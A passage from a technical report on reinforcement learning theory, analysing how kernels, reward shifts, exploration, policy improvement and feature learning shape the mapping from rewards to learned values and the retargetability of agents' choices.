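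For one-hot inputs, the symmetry extends beyond the fixed-kernel regime. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) shows that if a fully connected network's initial first-layer weights are independent draws from the same distribution, permuting the input coordinates in both the training and test data does not change the distribution of the trained network's predictions. This holds at any width and depth, including with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) proves the corresponding result for gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent with real-valued targets. The symmetry holds because the first layer initially treats all coordinates alike, and each update preserves this.

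With one-hot inputs, permuting the coordinates is the same as permuting the states. For terminal outcomes, TD learning is ordinary regression on the rewards, so these results apply directly. If training treats the outcomes alike, permuting the rewards permutes the distribution of learned values over random seeds in the same way. The proof of Theorem A.13 uses only this symmetry, not the linear map. With one outcome in $A$ and two in $B$, each orbit contains at least twice as many reward functions for which $B$ is more likely to be chosen than $A$ as reward functions for which $A$ is more likely. This holds at any width and stopping time, including for networks that learn features.

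But one-hot inputs also remove a main reason for using a neural network. If every pair of different states has the same kernel entry, the network cannot treat a new state as more similar to one known state than to another. Such symmetry can greatly increase the number of examples needed for learning. Li and colleagues construct a classification task where any learner whose predictions stay the same when all inputs are rotated needs examples in proportion to at least the square of the input's dimension, while a convolutional network needs only a fixed number. Agents that learn from images or sensor readings generally have unequal kernel entries, so guarantees based on the symmetry do not apply to them.

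Equal sampling matters too. For a table of values, the kernel is the identity, which is exchangeable, but the agent still learns the value of a rarely sampled outcome more slowly. Suppose half of the samples come from outcome 1 and a quarter from each of the others. With time measured as in the equation with $D$, an agent with rewards of $(9, 10, 0)$ has learned values of 5.69, 3.93 and 0 at $t = 2$. It picks $A$ in four of the six orderings of these rewards, like the network with unequal generalisation.

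### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same constant to every reward in the three-outcome example leaves the exact ranking alone, because each option yields exactly one reward. But it can change the learner's choice. With rewards of $(9, 10, 0)$, the learned values at $t=1$ are 5.69 for outcome 1 and 4.73 for outcome 2, so the learner picks $A$. With 5 added to every reward, they become $(14, 15, 5)$, and the learned values are

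$$V_1 = (8.85,\; 8.98,\; 8.03).$$

The learner now picks $B$. The rows of $M_1$ sum to 0.632, 0.850 and 0.850, so each unit added to every reward raises the values in $B$ by 0.218 more than the value in $A$. Adding any constant above 4.4 reverses the choice.

The size of the constant determines the whole count. Over the six orderings of 10, 9 and 0:

| Constant added to every reward | Orderings in which the learner at $t=1$ picks $B$ |
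|---|---|
| below −37.2 | 0 |
| −37.2 to 4.4 | 2 |
| 4.4 to 9.5 | 4 |
| above 9.5 | 6 |

The exact count is 4 in every row, so a count taken from partly trained agents can depend on where the designer put the zero of the reward scale. Retargetable choices between two options do not have this problem, because their rows have equal sums.

More generally, when values start at zero, a constant shift leaves all comparisons between states unchanged throughout training if $\sum_j K(i,j)\,d_j$, the state's total similarity to the training data, is the same for every state $i$. This condition applies to terminal outcomes and to environments without terminal states. The example does not meet it, because the sums are in the ratio 1 : 1.9 : 1.9.

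Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that a positive reward shift is equivalent to a pessimistic initialisation, and a negative shift to an optimistic one. Adding $c$ to every reward raises all exact values by $c/(1-\gamma)$ but does not change the network's initial output, so when $c$ is positive the network starts lower relative to its targets.

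In the fixed-kernel regime, this equivalence is exact. Write $a$ for the amount by which the shift raises the exact values, which is $c/(1-\gamma)$ without terminal states and $c$ in the three-outcome example. Substituting into the solution for $V_t$ gives

$$V_t^{\text{shifted}} = a\mathbf{1} + e^{-tG}(V_0 - a\mathbf{1}) + (I - e^{-tG})V^*,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $V^*$ holds the exact values before the shift. Apart from the first term, which affects all states equally, this is the original training run started $a$ lower. In the example, adding 5 to the rewards has the same effect on the choice as starting all three predictions at −5. Outcomes 2 and 3 lose this pessimism faster because their updates support each other.

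A shift can also change the exact ranking if episodes differ in length. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Sun and colleagues overlook this case. Suppose outcome 1 has a reward of 9, outcome 2 has a reward of 10 but takes one extra step with a reward of zero, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The longer route is worth 9.9, which is better than 9. Subtracting 5 from every reward, including the one for the extra step, makes the shorter route worth 4 and the longer route worth −0.05, so outcome 1 is now better.

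Experiments confirm that practical algorithms are sensitive to reward shifts that should not matter. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained Q-learning agents to accept or reject jobs arriving at a set of servers, and added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to all rewards. The task never ends, so the shift does not change how policies rank by average reward. The agents still learned very differently across the five versions. In a game of catching falling fruit, performance also depended on the shift, for both linear models and neural networks.

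The queueing agents stored their values in a table, so generalisation between states cannot explain their result. In a table, a shift affects the comparisons only if training samples the states unevenly or the values influence which data the agent collects, and both are normal in Q-learning. The experiments therefore show that shifts matter in practice, but not how much of the effect is due to the kernel.

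Naik and colleagues propose subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward, which made the agents' learning almost independent of the shift. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that a version of this method increased the reward rate on simulated robotics tasks by an average of 9% to 158%, depending on the algorithm.

Centring the rewards removes the arbitrary zero of the reward scale but does not correct the uneven generalisation. In the three-outcome example, the average of 10, 9 and 0 is 6.33, so centring shifts each reward by −6.33. The table above shows that with this shift the learner still picks $B$ in only two of the six orderings.

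### Near ties and the random start

A constant error in the starting values affects a comparison only if the states lose it at different speeds. A random initialisation gives each state a different error, so it can affect comparisons even when the kernel is exchangeable. For two options, a network with a given seed picks $A$ when

$$d^\top r + \beta > 0,$$

where $\beta$ is the difference between the two options' offsets. It depends on the seed but not on the rewards.

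Suppose a permutation turns $d$ into $-d$. Training from the same seed with the permuted rewards gives the comparison $-d^\top r + \beta$. The choice reverses if $|d^\top r|$ is larger than $|\beta|$. If it is smaller, the network picks the option with the larger offset both before and after the permutation. A single network with a nonzero $\beta$ is therefore never exactly retargetable in both directions over all reward vectors.

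The frequency of such failures follows from the result of Zanger and colleagues that, in the infinite-width limit, trained values are normally distributed over random seeds, with a covariance that does not depend on the rewards. The difference $\beta$ then has a mean of zero and some standard deviation $\sigma$, which is the same for every member of an orbit. The share of seeds for which the permutation reverses the choice depends only on the ratio of the reward-driven gap to $\sigma$:

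| Gap $\lvert d^\top r\rvert$ | Seeds for which the choice reverses |
|---|---|
| $0.1\,\sigma$ | 8% |
| $1\,\sigma$ | 68% |
| $2\,\sigma$ | 95% |

The option with the higher average value still wins for more than half of the random seeds, however small the gap, so the two-option test is still an exact test of which option is more likely to win. But when an orbit has several near ties, the counts can differ between networks.

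With more than two options, the averages may not be enough for Theorem A.13 to apply. The theorem requires the choice to depend only on the options' scores, but the offsets of two options can have different variances or different correlations with the other offsets, and permuting the rewards does not exchange these. The theorem still applies to the probabilities over seeds if the distribution of the offsets has the same symmetry as the rows of $M$.

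In the three-outcome example, the offset at $t=1$ is $e^{-K}V_0$. Initial outputs of −1, 1 and −1 lower the value of outcome 1 by 0.37 and raise that of outcome 2 by 0.90. For rewards of $(9, 10, 0)$, the learned values of outcomes 1 and 2 become 5.32 and 5.63, and the network correctly picks $B$ because this seed's initial outputs happen to cancel the kernel's error. If the initial outputs had the opposite signs, the three learned values would be 6.06, 3.82 and 4.68, and the lead of outcome 1 over the best outcome in $B$ would grow from 0.96 to 1.38.

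## What changes when the agent improves its policy and collects its own data?

The reward-to-value matrix applies when the policy and the data stay the same while the rewards vary. When an agent learns to act, the rewards change its policy, and the policy changes which transitions the agent records. The learned values are then only piecewise linear in the rewards.

### The maximum in Q-learning

Q-learning estimates an action value $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible. After a transition to state $s'$ with reward $r$, its target is

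$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Suppose an agent can take an exit, which ends the episode, or open a door to a room. In the room it goes left or right, and either move ends the episode. Opening the door earns no reward, and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the door's exact score is $0.9\max(r_{\text{left}}, r_{\text{right}})$. The numbers in this example are derived here.

| Rewards (exit, left, right) | Score of exit | Score of door | Choice |
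|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.9 | door |
| (0.6, 0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.9 | door |
| Sum: (1.2, 1, 1) | 1.2 | 0.9 | exit |

The agent opens the door under each of the first two reward vectors but not under their sum. This could not happen with a linear map, which would give the door a score of 1.8 in the last row. The first score of 0.9 depends on the agent going left and the second on it going right, and it can't do both.

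Scaling works better, provided the estimates start at zero. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number then doesn't change which action has the highest estimate, so every estimate is multiplied by the same number throughout training. A negative factor can change the best action, so it doesn't simply scale the values. Some agents also clip each reward to its sign. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, point out that this discards the size of the rewards. With clipping, swapping rewards of 10 and 5 has no effect.

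The maximum also affects counts over an orbit. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, an agent that takes the maximum opens the door in four of the six orderings, as in the earlier door example. An agent that evaluates a fixed policy of going left or right at random takes the exit in four of the six. Having more outcomes behind the door helps only if the agent later chooses the best of them, so in this example the agent prefers the larger set in most orderings only with policy improvement.

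### A different matrix for each greedy policy

As with frozen targets, the average update is linear as long as the greedy policy stays the same. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, use this to analyse Q-learning with linear features and ε-greedy exploration, where the agent takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the greedy action otherwise. Their analysis also applies to a fixed-kernel network that starts with zero output, if the features are the network's initial gradients.

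They divide the parameter space into regions that each have one greedy policy. Rearranging their equations for the region of policy $a$ gives an equilibrium at $Q = M_a r$, provided the inverse exists, with

$$M_a = \Phi\,\big[\Phi^\top D_a(I-\gamma P_a)\Phi\big]^{-1}\Phi^\top D_a.$$

This is the earlier formula for a model with few parameters, except that $\Phi$ now has a row for each state-action pair, and the sampling weights $D_a$ and transitions $P_a$ depend on the greedy policy. Rewards therefore affect values both directly and through the choice of matrix. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) describes a similar switched linear system for tabular agents that learn from complete returns, so switching can occur without bootstrapping.

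The values $M_a r$ are an equilibrium of the whole system only if $a$ is the greedy policy for those values. The earlier model with values $w$ and $2w$ shows what can go wrong. Let these be the values of two actions in a single state, and set $\gamma = 0$ to remove bootstrapping. Action 2 is greedy when $w$ is positive, and action 1 when $w$ is negative. If training samples both actions equally, $w$ converges to $(r_1+2r_2)/5$. This gives $w = -0.2$ for rewards of $(1,-1)$ and $w = 0.2$ for rewards of $(-1,1)$, so the agent chooses the better action in both cases.

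Now let the agent collect its own data with $\epsilon = 0.2$, so that 90% of the samples come from the greedy action. These results are also derived here:

| Rewards | Solution for $w$ if action 1 is greedy | Solution for $w$ if action 2 is greedy | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.54 | −0.46 | none |
| (−1, 1) | −0.54 | 0.46 | two |

In the first row, neither solution has the sign that its greedy action requires. Training pushes $w$ towards zero from both sides, and the greedy action keeps switching. In the second row, both solutions have the required sign. If $w$ starts negative, the agent settles on action 1, the worse action. Swapping two rewards changes the number of equilibria from zero to two, even though the kernel is fixed and the map is linear for any fixed dataset.

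More exploration would help in this example, because when $\epsilon$ is above two thirds, the only equilibrium is one where the agent makes the correct choice. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning* (2025) also finds cases with no solution, one solution or several, depending on $\epsilon$. In another of its examples, more exploration creates a solution with the optimal policy, but Q-learning cannot converge to it.

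The outcome can also vary between runs with the same rewards. Gopalan and Thoppe ran a linear version of the deep Q-network (DQN) algorithm three times on a problem with two states and two actions. The features could represent the optimal values exactly, and every run started from the same parameters, with a policy close to optimal. One run converged to the optimal policy, another converged to a worse policy, and the third ended up oscillating between two suboptimal policies. An orbit count based on one run per reward vector could therefore partly reflect chance.

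An invertible kernel rules out these extra equilibria if exploration keeps sampling every state-action pair (derived here). The kernel then cancels as it does under a fixed policy, leaving the exact optimal values as the only equilibrium. Training reaches these values if it converges, and Cai and colleagues prove convergence for very wide networks under additional conditions.

### Rewards that the agent never finds

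As in the earlier one-transition dataset, a reward cannot affect the learned values unless a recorded transition contains it. This also holds outside the fixed-kernel regime. Two training runs with the same random seed but different reward functions are identical until the agent receives a reward that differs between them, so if it never receives one, both runs learn the same policy.

How much this matters depends on how hard the rewards are to find. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes an easy case, in which an agent tries five actions and keeps the best. The probability that it never tries the best one in $T$ trials is at most $(1-\epsilon/4)^T$, or about 8% for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $T=100$. But if a reward requires twenty correct choices in a row, each between two actions, random play finds it about once in a million attempts.

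Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items in a temple full of traps. They consider rewards that depend on the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end. The player can get only a key in the first room, and the other items are in other rooms. They prove that an ideal reward maximiser leaves the first room under at least three times as many permutations of the item rewards as it stays under.

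DQN explores too poorly to leave that room, whatever the rewards for the items, so it cannot be retargeted to outcomes outside it. The count for an ideal maximiser therefore does not apply to DQN. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are more retargetable because they discover more of the available outcomes.

They illustrate the idea with an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and reach a sword. They argue that if it stays for the key, swapping the rewards for key and sword makes it leave. But they also say the player can finish with both items. If both rewards are positive, having both is better than having only the key, so a fully optimising agent would leave under either assignment and still satisfy the definition of retargetability.

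Exploration in this game has improved a great deal since the 2022 DQN example. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run many copies of the game with mostly random actions and restart failed copies from the most promising saved state. They then train a policy on the best trajectories. The policy scores 196,312 on average, compared with 43,791 for Go-Explore, an earlier method that also returns to saved states, and 8,152 for random network distillation (RND), which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states.

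This kind of search needs a simulator that can return to earlier states. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, learns from a single stream of play without such resets. It uses a form of Q-learning but also learns skills that last many steps, which let it reach the first key in a handful of decisions instead of about 70. Wayfarer scored higher on Montezuma's Revenge than the other agents in their comparison, though humans still do at least as well.

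*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most methods that reward novelty still fail to score at all in Montezuma's Revenge. Its own method scores within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

The newer methods also make exploration less dependent on the task's rewards. Mhammedi and Cohan rank saved states by score and use unfamiliarity only to break ties, but ties are common when rewards are rare. Wayfarer learns its skills from how observations change over time, without using the game's rewards, although the rewards influence when it uses those skills. If a designer moved the rewards to other rooms, these agents would be more likely than DQN to find them.

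Changing the data can also improve a learner without changing its update rule. St-Arnaud and colleagues used an optimisation solver to search a small grid world for state-action pairs with extreme predicted values, and added them to the training data. The average score after 1,000 learning steps rose from 0 to 0.10 for DQN and from 0.74 to 1.02 for a variant with a softer maximum. The second gain is only slightly larger than the reported standard deviations, which are above 0.2. The solver requires a description of the environment's rules, which most agents do not have.

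When the agent improves its policy and collects its own data, permuting the rewards still just relabels the results, as long as the permutation preserves all the symmetries of training (derived here). It must now preserve the starting state and the initial policy as well as the transitions and the kernel. In Montezuma's Revenge, exchanging the first room with another would move the starting state, so a guarantee based on this symmetry cannot cover that exchange, however evenly the network generalises.

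### Policy gradients with a fixed kernel

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network outputs a preference $h(s,a)$ for each action, and the agent takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{h(s,a)}}{\sum_c e^{h(s,c)}}.$$

After trying an action, the algorithm makes it more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. Let $\hat A$ be the estimated size of this difference, known as the advantage. The parameters move by $\eta\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)$. With a fixed kernel on state-action pairs, the preference for action $b$ in another state $s'$ then changes by

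$$\Delta h(s',b) = \eta\hat A\Big[K\big((s',b),(s,a)\big) - \sum_c \pi(c\mid s)\,K\big((s',b),(s,c)\big)\Big].$$

We derived this formula and the next two examples for this report. Suppose the agent has two actions, equally likely in each of two states. The kernel is 1 between a state-action pair and itself, 0.8 between the same action in the two states, and 0 between different actions. An update with $\eta\hat A = 1$ raises the probability of the chosen action from 50% to 73% in the state where the agent tried it and to 69% in the other state.

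If the agent already took that action 90% of the time in the first state, the same update would change the preferences only a fifth as much. The effect of a reward therefore depends on the current policy, which depends on earlier rewards, so the final preferences are nonlinear in the rewards even though the kernel is fixed.

*Sampling Complexity of TD and PPO in RKHS* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Its theory works with functions instead of network parameters and includes the neural tangent kernel as a special case. In each round, a critic estimates the current policy's value from fresh data. For a fixed policy and dataset, the critic's solution is the earlier regularised matrix $M_\beta$ applied to the rewards, with state-action pairs as inputs.

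Write $M_j$ for this matrix in round $j$ and $\eta_j$ for the size of the policy step. Starting from a uniform policy, the preferences after $k$ rounds are, up to a constant in each state,

$$h_k = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \eta_j\, M_j\, r.$$

The first matrix, $M_0$, does not depend on the rewards, because the agent collects the first data with its initial policy. Every later matrix depends on them, because the rewards have already changed the policy the agent evaluates and the data it uses. The final preferences are still a matrix times the reward vector, but the rewards help determine the matrix.

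In the example with the door, suppose the agent at first goes left or right with equal probability, the critic is exact, and each policy step has size 1. The critic's value for the door is then:

| Rewards (left, right) | Round 1 | Round 2 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.9 |
| (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.9 |
| (1, 1) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| (2, 0) | 0.90 | 1.59 | 1.8 |

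In round 1, adding two reward functions adds their values and doubling the rewards doubles the values, but neither holds in round 2. Doubling the left reward then more than doubles the door's value, because it also makes the agent go left more often. After many rounds the policy is nearly greedy, so doubling the rewards again roughly doubles the values, but additivity still fails, as in Q-learning.

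Zou and colleagues prove that with step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$ and enough fresh samples in each round, the gap between the best policy found and the optimal one shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$. But they assume the sampling distribution gives every state-action pair some minimum density. This assumption excludes the problem DQN has in Montezuma's Revenge. It also becomes harder to meet as the policy concentrates on a few actions.

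The experiments used finite networks in which the policy and the critic shared all parameters and trained on a combined loss. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, the method reached the maximum score more reliably than standard PPO. These results support the training method but do not test whether the critic stays linear in the rewards for a fixed policy and dataset.

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models after their initial training on text, as Mhammedi and Cohan note. The formula for $M_j$ requires a critic trained by TD learning, so it does not apply to language model training that scores whole responses without a critic. The formula for preferences could still describe how reinforcing one response changes the probability of others, as long as the kernel stays nearly fixed.

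## How does feature learning change the map from reward to value?

When a network learns features, the learned values are still a matrix times the reward vector. But the matrix depends on the rewards, because training on different rewards leads to different kernels.

### A matrix that depends on the rewards

Keep the policy and the data fixed, and let $K_t$ be the kernel at time $t$. The values follow

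$$\frac{dV}{dt} = K_t D\,(r + \gamma PV - V).$$

Write $U_t(r)$ for the matrix that turns the initial distance from the exact values into the distance at time $t$. With a fixed kernel this is $e^{-tG}$. With a changing kernel it depends on every kernel that training has passed through, and so on the rewards. The earlier derivation then gives

$$V_t = U_t(r)\,V_0 + M_t(r)\,r, \qquad M_t(r) = \big(I - U_t(r)\big)(I-\gamma P)^{-1}.$$

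This formula and the numerical examples in this section were derived for this report. The values for $r_1 + r_2$ need not equal the sum of the values for $r_1$ and $r_2$, because each of the three reward vectors has its own matrix. The offset $U_t(r)V_0$ also depends on the rewards, so subtracting the outputs of a run with zero rewards no longer isolates the matrix.

If training covers every state and brings all TD errors to zero, $U_t(r)$ shrinks to zero and the matrix becomes $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$ for every reward vector. So feature learning affects the final values only where a fixed kernel would also affect them, for example at states outside the data. If training stops early, feature learning can change the values at any state.

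### An example with three input coordinates

Suppose an agent has seen two states, with observations $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$. Each ends the episode, so TD learning is ordinary regression on their rewards. The agent must then value an unseen state with observation $(0,0,1)$. A linear model with weights $\beta_1, \beta_2, \beta_3$ fits the data if $\beta_1+\beta_3$ equals the first state's reward and $\beta_2+\beta_3$ equals the second's. Many choices of weights fit, and the model's value for the unseen state is $\beta_3$.

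Which fit training reaches depends on how the network represents the weights. In a diagonal linear network, each input coordinate has two trainable weights of its own, and

$$\beta_i = w_{+,i}^2 - w_{-,i}^2.$$

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analyses this network when all trainable weights start at the same size $s$, assuming that training takes infinitesimal steps on the squared error and reaches zero error. As $s$ grows, the kernel stays nearly fixed and training approaches the fit with the smallest sum of squares $\sum_i \beta_i^2$. As $s$ shrinks towards zero, training approaches the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values $\sum_i |\beta_i|$. This favours sparse fits, where most of the $\beta_i$ are zero, and no fixed kernel reproduces that preference.

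For rewards $(a,b)$, the fixed-kernel fit gives the unseen state the mean of $a$, $b$ and 0, and the sparse fit gives it their median. The table also shows results for $s=0.1$, calculated from Woodworth and colleagues' formula for intermediate scales. The last column shows the kernel entry between the two observed states after training with $s=0.1$, normalized to give the cosine similarity of their gradients. Before training, this similarity is 0.50.

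| Rewards | Unseen value, fixed kernel | Unseen value, limit of small $s$ | Unseen value, $s=0.1$ | Similarity after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| (0, 1) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| (1, 1) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

With a fixed kernel, the unseen state's values for rewards $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ add up to its value for $(1,1)$. In the sparse limit, the first two values are both 0, but the value for $(1,1)$ is 1. When both training states have the same reward, the smallest sum of absolute weights that fits the rewards puts all the weight on the coordinate they share, which the unseen state also has. When only one state has a reward, the smallest sum puts the weight on that state's private coordinate instead.

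The kernel changes accordingly. During training the product $w_{+,i}w_{-,i}$ stays constant, which gives

$$K(x,x') = 4\sum_i \sqrt{\beta_i^2 + 4s^4}\;x_i x_i'.$$

Coordinates with large learned weights therefore contribute more to the kernel. After training on $(1,1)$, most of the kernel comes from the shared coordinate, so an update at one state carries over strongly to the other. After training on $(1,-1)$, an update at one state has little effect on the other.

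Bootstrapping can spread this nonlinearity to trained states. Suppose a state in the data has its own input coordinate and zero reward, and leads to the unseen state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first state's value is 0.9 times the unseen state's value. In the sparse limit, this gives 0 for rewards of $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ and 0.9 for $(1,1)$, even though training has brought that state's TD error to zero.

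Feature learning can also change how many reward assignments in an orbit lead the agent to choose the unseen state. Suppose the agent can choose either that state or an exit with its own input coordinate. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 4 and 3 to the exit and the two observed states. With a fixed kernel, the agent picks the unseen state in four of them. In the sparse limit, the unseen state's value is the smaller of the two observed rewards, so the agent picks it only in the two assignments that give the exit the smallest reward. The sparse-limit count is two for any three different positive rewards, but the fixed-kernel count depends on their sizes and is zero for 10, 9 and 8.

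### When the rewards push a network out of the fixed-kernel regime

For intermediate $s$, the size of the rewards also matters. Multiplying all rewards by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $s$ by $\sqrt c$ and then multiplying the resulting values by $c$. With $s = 1$ and rewards of $(1,0)$, the unseen state has a value of 0.330, very close to the fixed-kernel answer. With the same initial weights and rewards of $(100,0)$, its value is 9.4, whereas a linear map would give 33. This departure from linearity at large rewards fits the lazy-training criterion of Chizat and colleagues, in which lazy training is less likely when the initial output is farther from the target.

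Woodworth and colleagues show that for some problems, reaching the sparse limit requires exponentially small initial weights, while moderately large ones are enough for the fixed-kernel limit. Adding layers makes the transition to sparse fits much quicker. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard initialisations were right at the edge of the fixed-kernel regime, so neither limit reliably describes an ordinary network.

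Small initial weights do not guarantee feature learning either. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) studies diagonal networks in which a unit's incoming and outgoing weights can start at different sizes, and reports that a strong imbalance pushes training back towards the fixed-kernel regime. The paper measures imbalance on a scale where 0 means equal sizes and values near 1 mean extreme imbalance. At 0.9, the quantity that controls the transition between regimes is 9.5 times as large as at 0.

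Sometimes a network that learns features still ends up with a kernel solution. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) describes a "silent alignment" effect, in which the kernel first takes its final shape and afterwards only grows in scale. If these two phases separate cleanly, the trained network equals kernel regression with the final kernel $K_r$:

$$f(x) = K_r(x,X)\,K_r(X,X)^{-1}\,r.$$

This formula is the same as the one for a fixed kernel, except that the kernel now depends on the rewards. The effect depends strongly on whether the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. In the example with $s=0.1$ and rewards of $(1,0)$, the trained network gives the unseen state a value of 0.09, while regression gives 0.05 with the final kernel and 0.33 with the initial kernel. The final kernel comes much closer than the initial one, but it isn't exact because in this example the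 kernel is still changing shape while the network fits the rewards.

### Mean-field theory for TD learning

The results above concern regression. For TD learning, the main theory of feature learning describes a very wide two-layer network by the distribution of its hidden units' parameters. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?*, write the network as

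$$Q(x) = \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma(x;\theta_i),$$

where $\sigma(x;\theta_i)$ is the contribution of hidden unit $i$. As the width $m$ grows and the step size shrinks, the collection of units approaches a smooth distribution $\rho_t$. The TD errors move this distribution, and up to a constant factor the kernel is an average over it:

$$K_t(x,x') = \int \nabla_\theta\sigma(x;\theta)^\top\,\nabla_\theta\sigma(x';\theta)\;d\rho_t(\theta).$$

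With the usual scaling $\alpha = \sqrt m$, the distribution barely moves in a wide network, but with a constant $\alpha$ it can move at any width.

Zhang and colleagues prove that at some point during training up to time $T$, the mean squared distance from the best solution is at most

$$\frac{C_1}{(1-\gamma)\,T} + \frac{C_2}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}.$$

The analysis assumes a fixed policy, samples from its long-run distribution, bounded rewards and smooth hidden units. The best solution here is the fixed point of TD within the functions the network can represent. The constant $C_1$ measures how far the initial distribution of units is from one that represents this solution, and $C_2$ depends on the same distance, so permuting the rewards can change both constants.

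More training shrinks the first term of the bound toward zero, but only a larger $\alpha$ does the same for the second. The distribution moves by at most order $1/\alpha^2$, so raising $\alpha$ enough to cut the second term by a factor of ten also cuts the limit on movement by a factor of a hundred. The theorem therefore covers networks whose features move, but it guarantees high accuracy only if they don't move much. Finite networks also have an approximation error that can grow exponentially with training time unless the network is wide enough.

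For the same kind of scaling, Agazzi and Lu prove that the network's values are exact if the distribution of hidden units converges. Their proof requires hidden units that can together approximate any value function, and an initial distribution that covers enough of the possible units. If some TD error remained, a group of units would correlate with it and their output weights would keep growing, so training could not have converged. But they do not prove that training converges. A fixed kernel guarantees convergence but is less able to represent value functions.

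If mean-field training converges to the exact values, the final map from reward to value is linear at the states it covers, even though the kernel depended on the rewards during training. Neither theorem restricts the values at states outside the data, where the map in the earlier example was nonlinear.

Zhang and colleagues extend their result to Q-learning with data from a fixed exploration policy, but they need an assumption they call strong. For any two value functions, the average squared difference over the sampled actions must be at least $(\gamma+\kappa)^2$ times the average squared difference between their maxima, for some positive $\kappa$. Suppose exploration picks between two actions equally often, and two value functions differ only in the value of the action that both rank highest. The average over sampled actions is then half the squared difference between the maxima, so the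 assumption fails if $\gamma$ is above about 0.71. A flexible network can represent such pairs, so the assumption is hard to satisfy at the discount factors practitioners normally use.

### What training the hidden weights adds

The mean-field results leave open how much a finite network gains from training its hidden weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, calculate this gain for two-layer ReLU networks in environments that they constructed for the purpose. Observations lie on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The rewards and transitions depend on quadratic functions of the observation that the learner does not know. As a result, whatever value estimate the learner uses for the next state, the average TD target for action $a$ has the form

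$$c_a + x^\top C_a x.$$

The learner has to find the constants $c_a$ and the quadratic parts $x^\top C_a x$ from raw observations.

Li and colleagues compare one full gradient step, which changes the hidden weights, output weights and output biases, with one head-only step, which changes only the output weights and biases. Both steps start from the same network with zero output and use the same targets, batch and step size. They produce identical output weights because both use gradients computed at the initial parameters, so any difference in the predictions comes from the hidden weights.

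In the limit of unlimited data and width, the full step moves the predictions $2(d+1)$ times as far towards the quadratic part of the target as the head-only step does. Of these $2(d+1)$ parts, the hidden weights contribute $2d+1$ and the output weights contribute one. Li and colleagues prove that the full step also gives a strictly smaller prediction error than the head-only step when the sample, batch and network are finite but large enough.

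The full step learns far more of the quadratic part than the head-only step, but both learn little. With $d=10$, two actions and an effective step size of 0.5, the formulas from Li and colleagues imply that the full step learns about 0.76% of the quadratic part and the head-only step about 0.035%. Li and colleagues also construct output weights that turn the updated hidden features into an accurate prediction. In the same example, these weights are about 138 times larger than the initial output weights because they must amplify a very small change in the features.

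The full response is the network's initial tangent kernel applied to the target, and the head-only response uses only the output layer's part of that kernel. Both are linear in the target, so this comparison does not show that the map from reward to value becomes nonlinear. It shows that training the hidden weights speeds up the learning of quadratic signals, which could be true even if the kernel never changed.

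In their theorem about many updates, the network also stays close to its initial kernel. The theorem covers a version of the environment with $H$ stages and a reward only at the last stage. Under random actions, every action at the earlier stages has the same true value. The maximum in the TD target creates a difference between these actions, which the earlier stages can learn from before the later stages are accurate. The proof compares the network with a process driven by the initial kernel. Over $K$ updates, each hidden unit's weights move by at most $6(K/H)\sqrt{d/m}$, which shrinks as the width $m$ grows. In a very wide network, any remaining nonlinearity in the rewards comes from the maximum, as it does in Q-learning with a fixed kernel.

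The construction is also narrow. With $d=10$ and a single quadratic feature, the difference between the two actions' optimal values shrinks by a factor of at least 480 with each stage further from the reward. The network width in the accompanying guarantee on the agent's total loss of reward grows like $d^6$, apart from other factors. Still, the theorem covers ordinary gradient updates with one step per target copy, whereas many earlier analyses assumed that the network nearly solves each regression before the target changes.

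### Why early TD targets can weaken generalisation

The rewards can also affect how strongly a network generalises. Lyle and colleagues study this through the size of the training steps. Training takes steps of finite size $\eta$, which drift away from the smooth path that the differential equation describes. A correction to the equation makes it follow the steps more closely.

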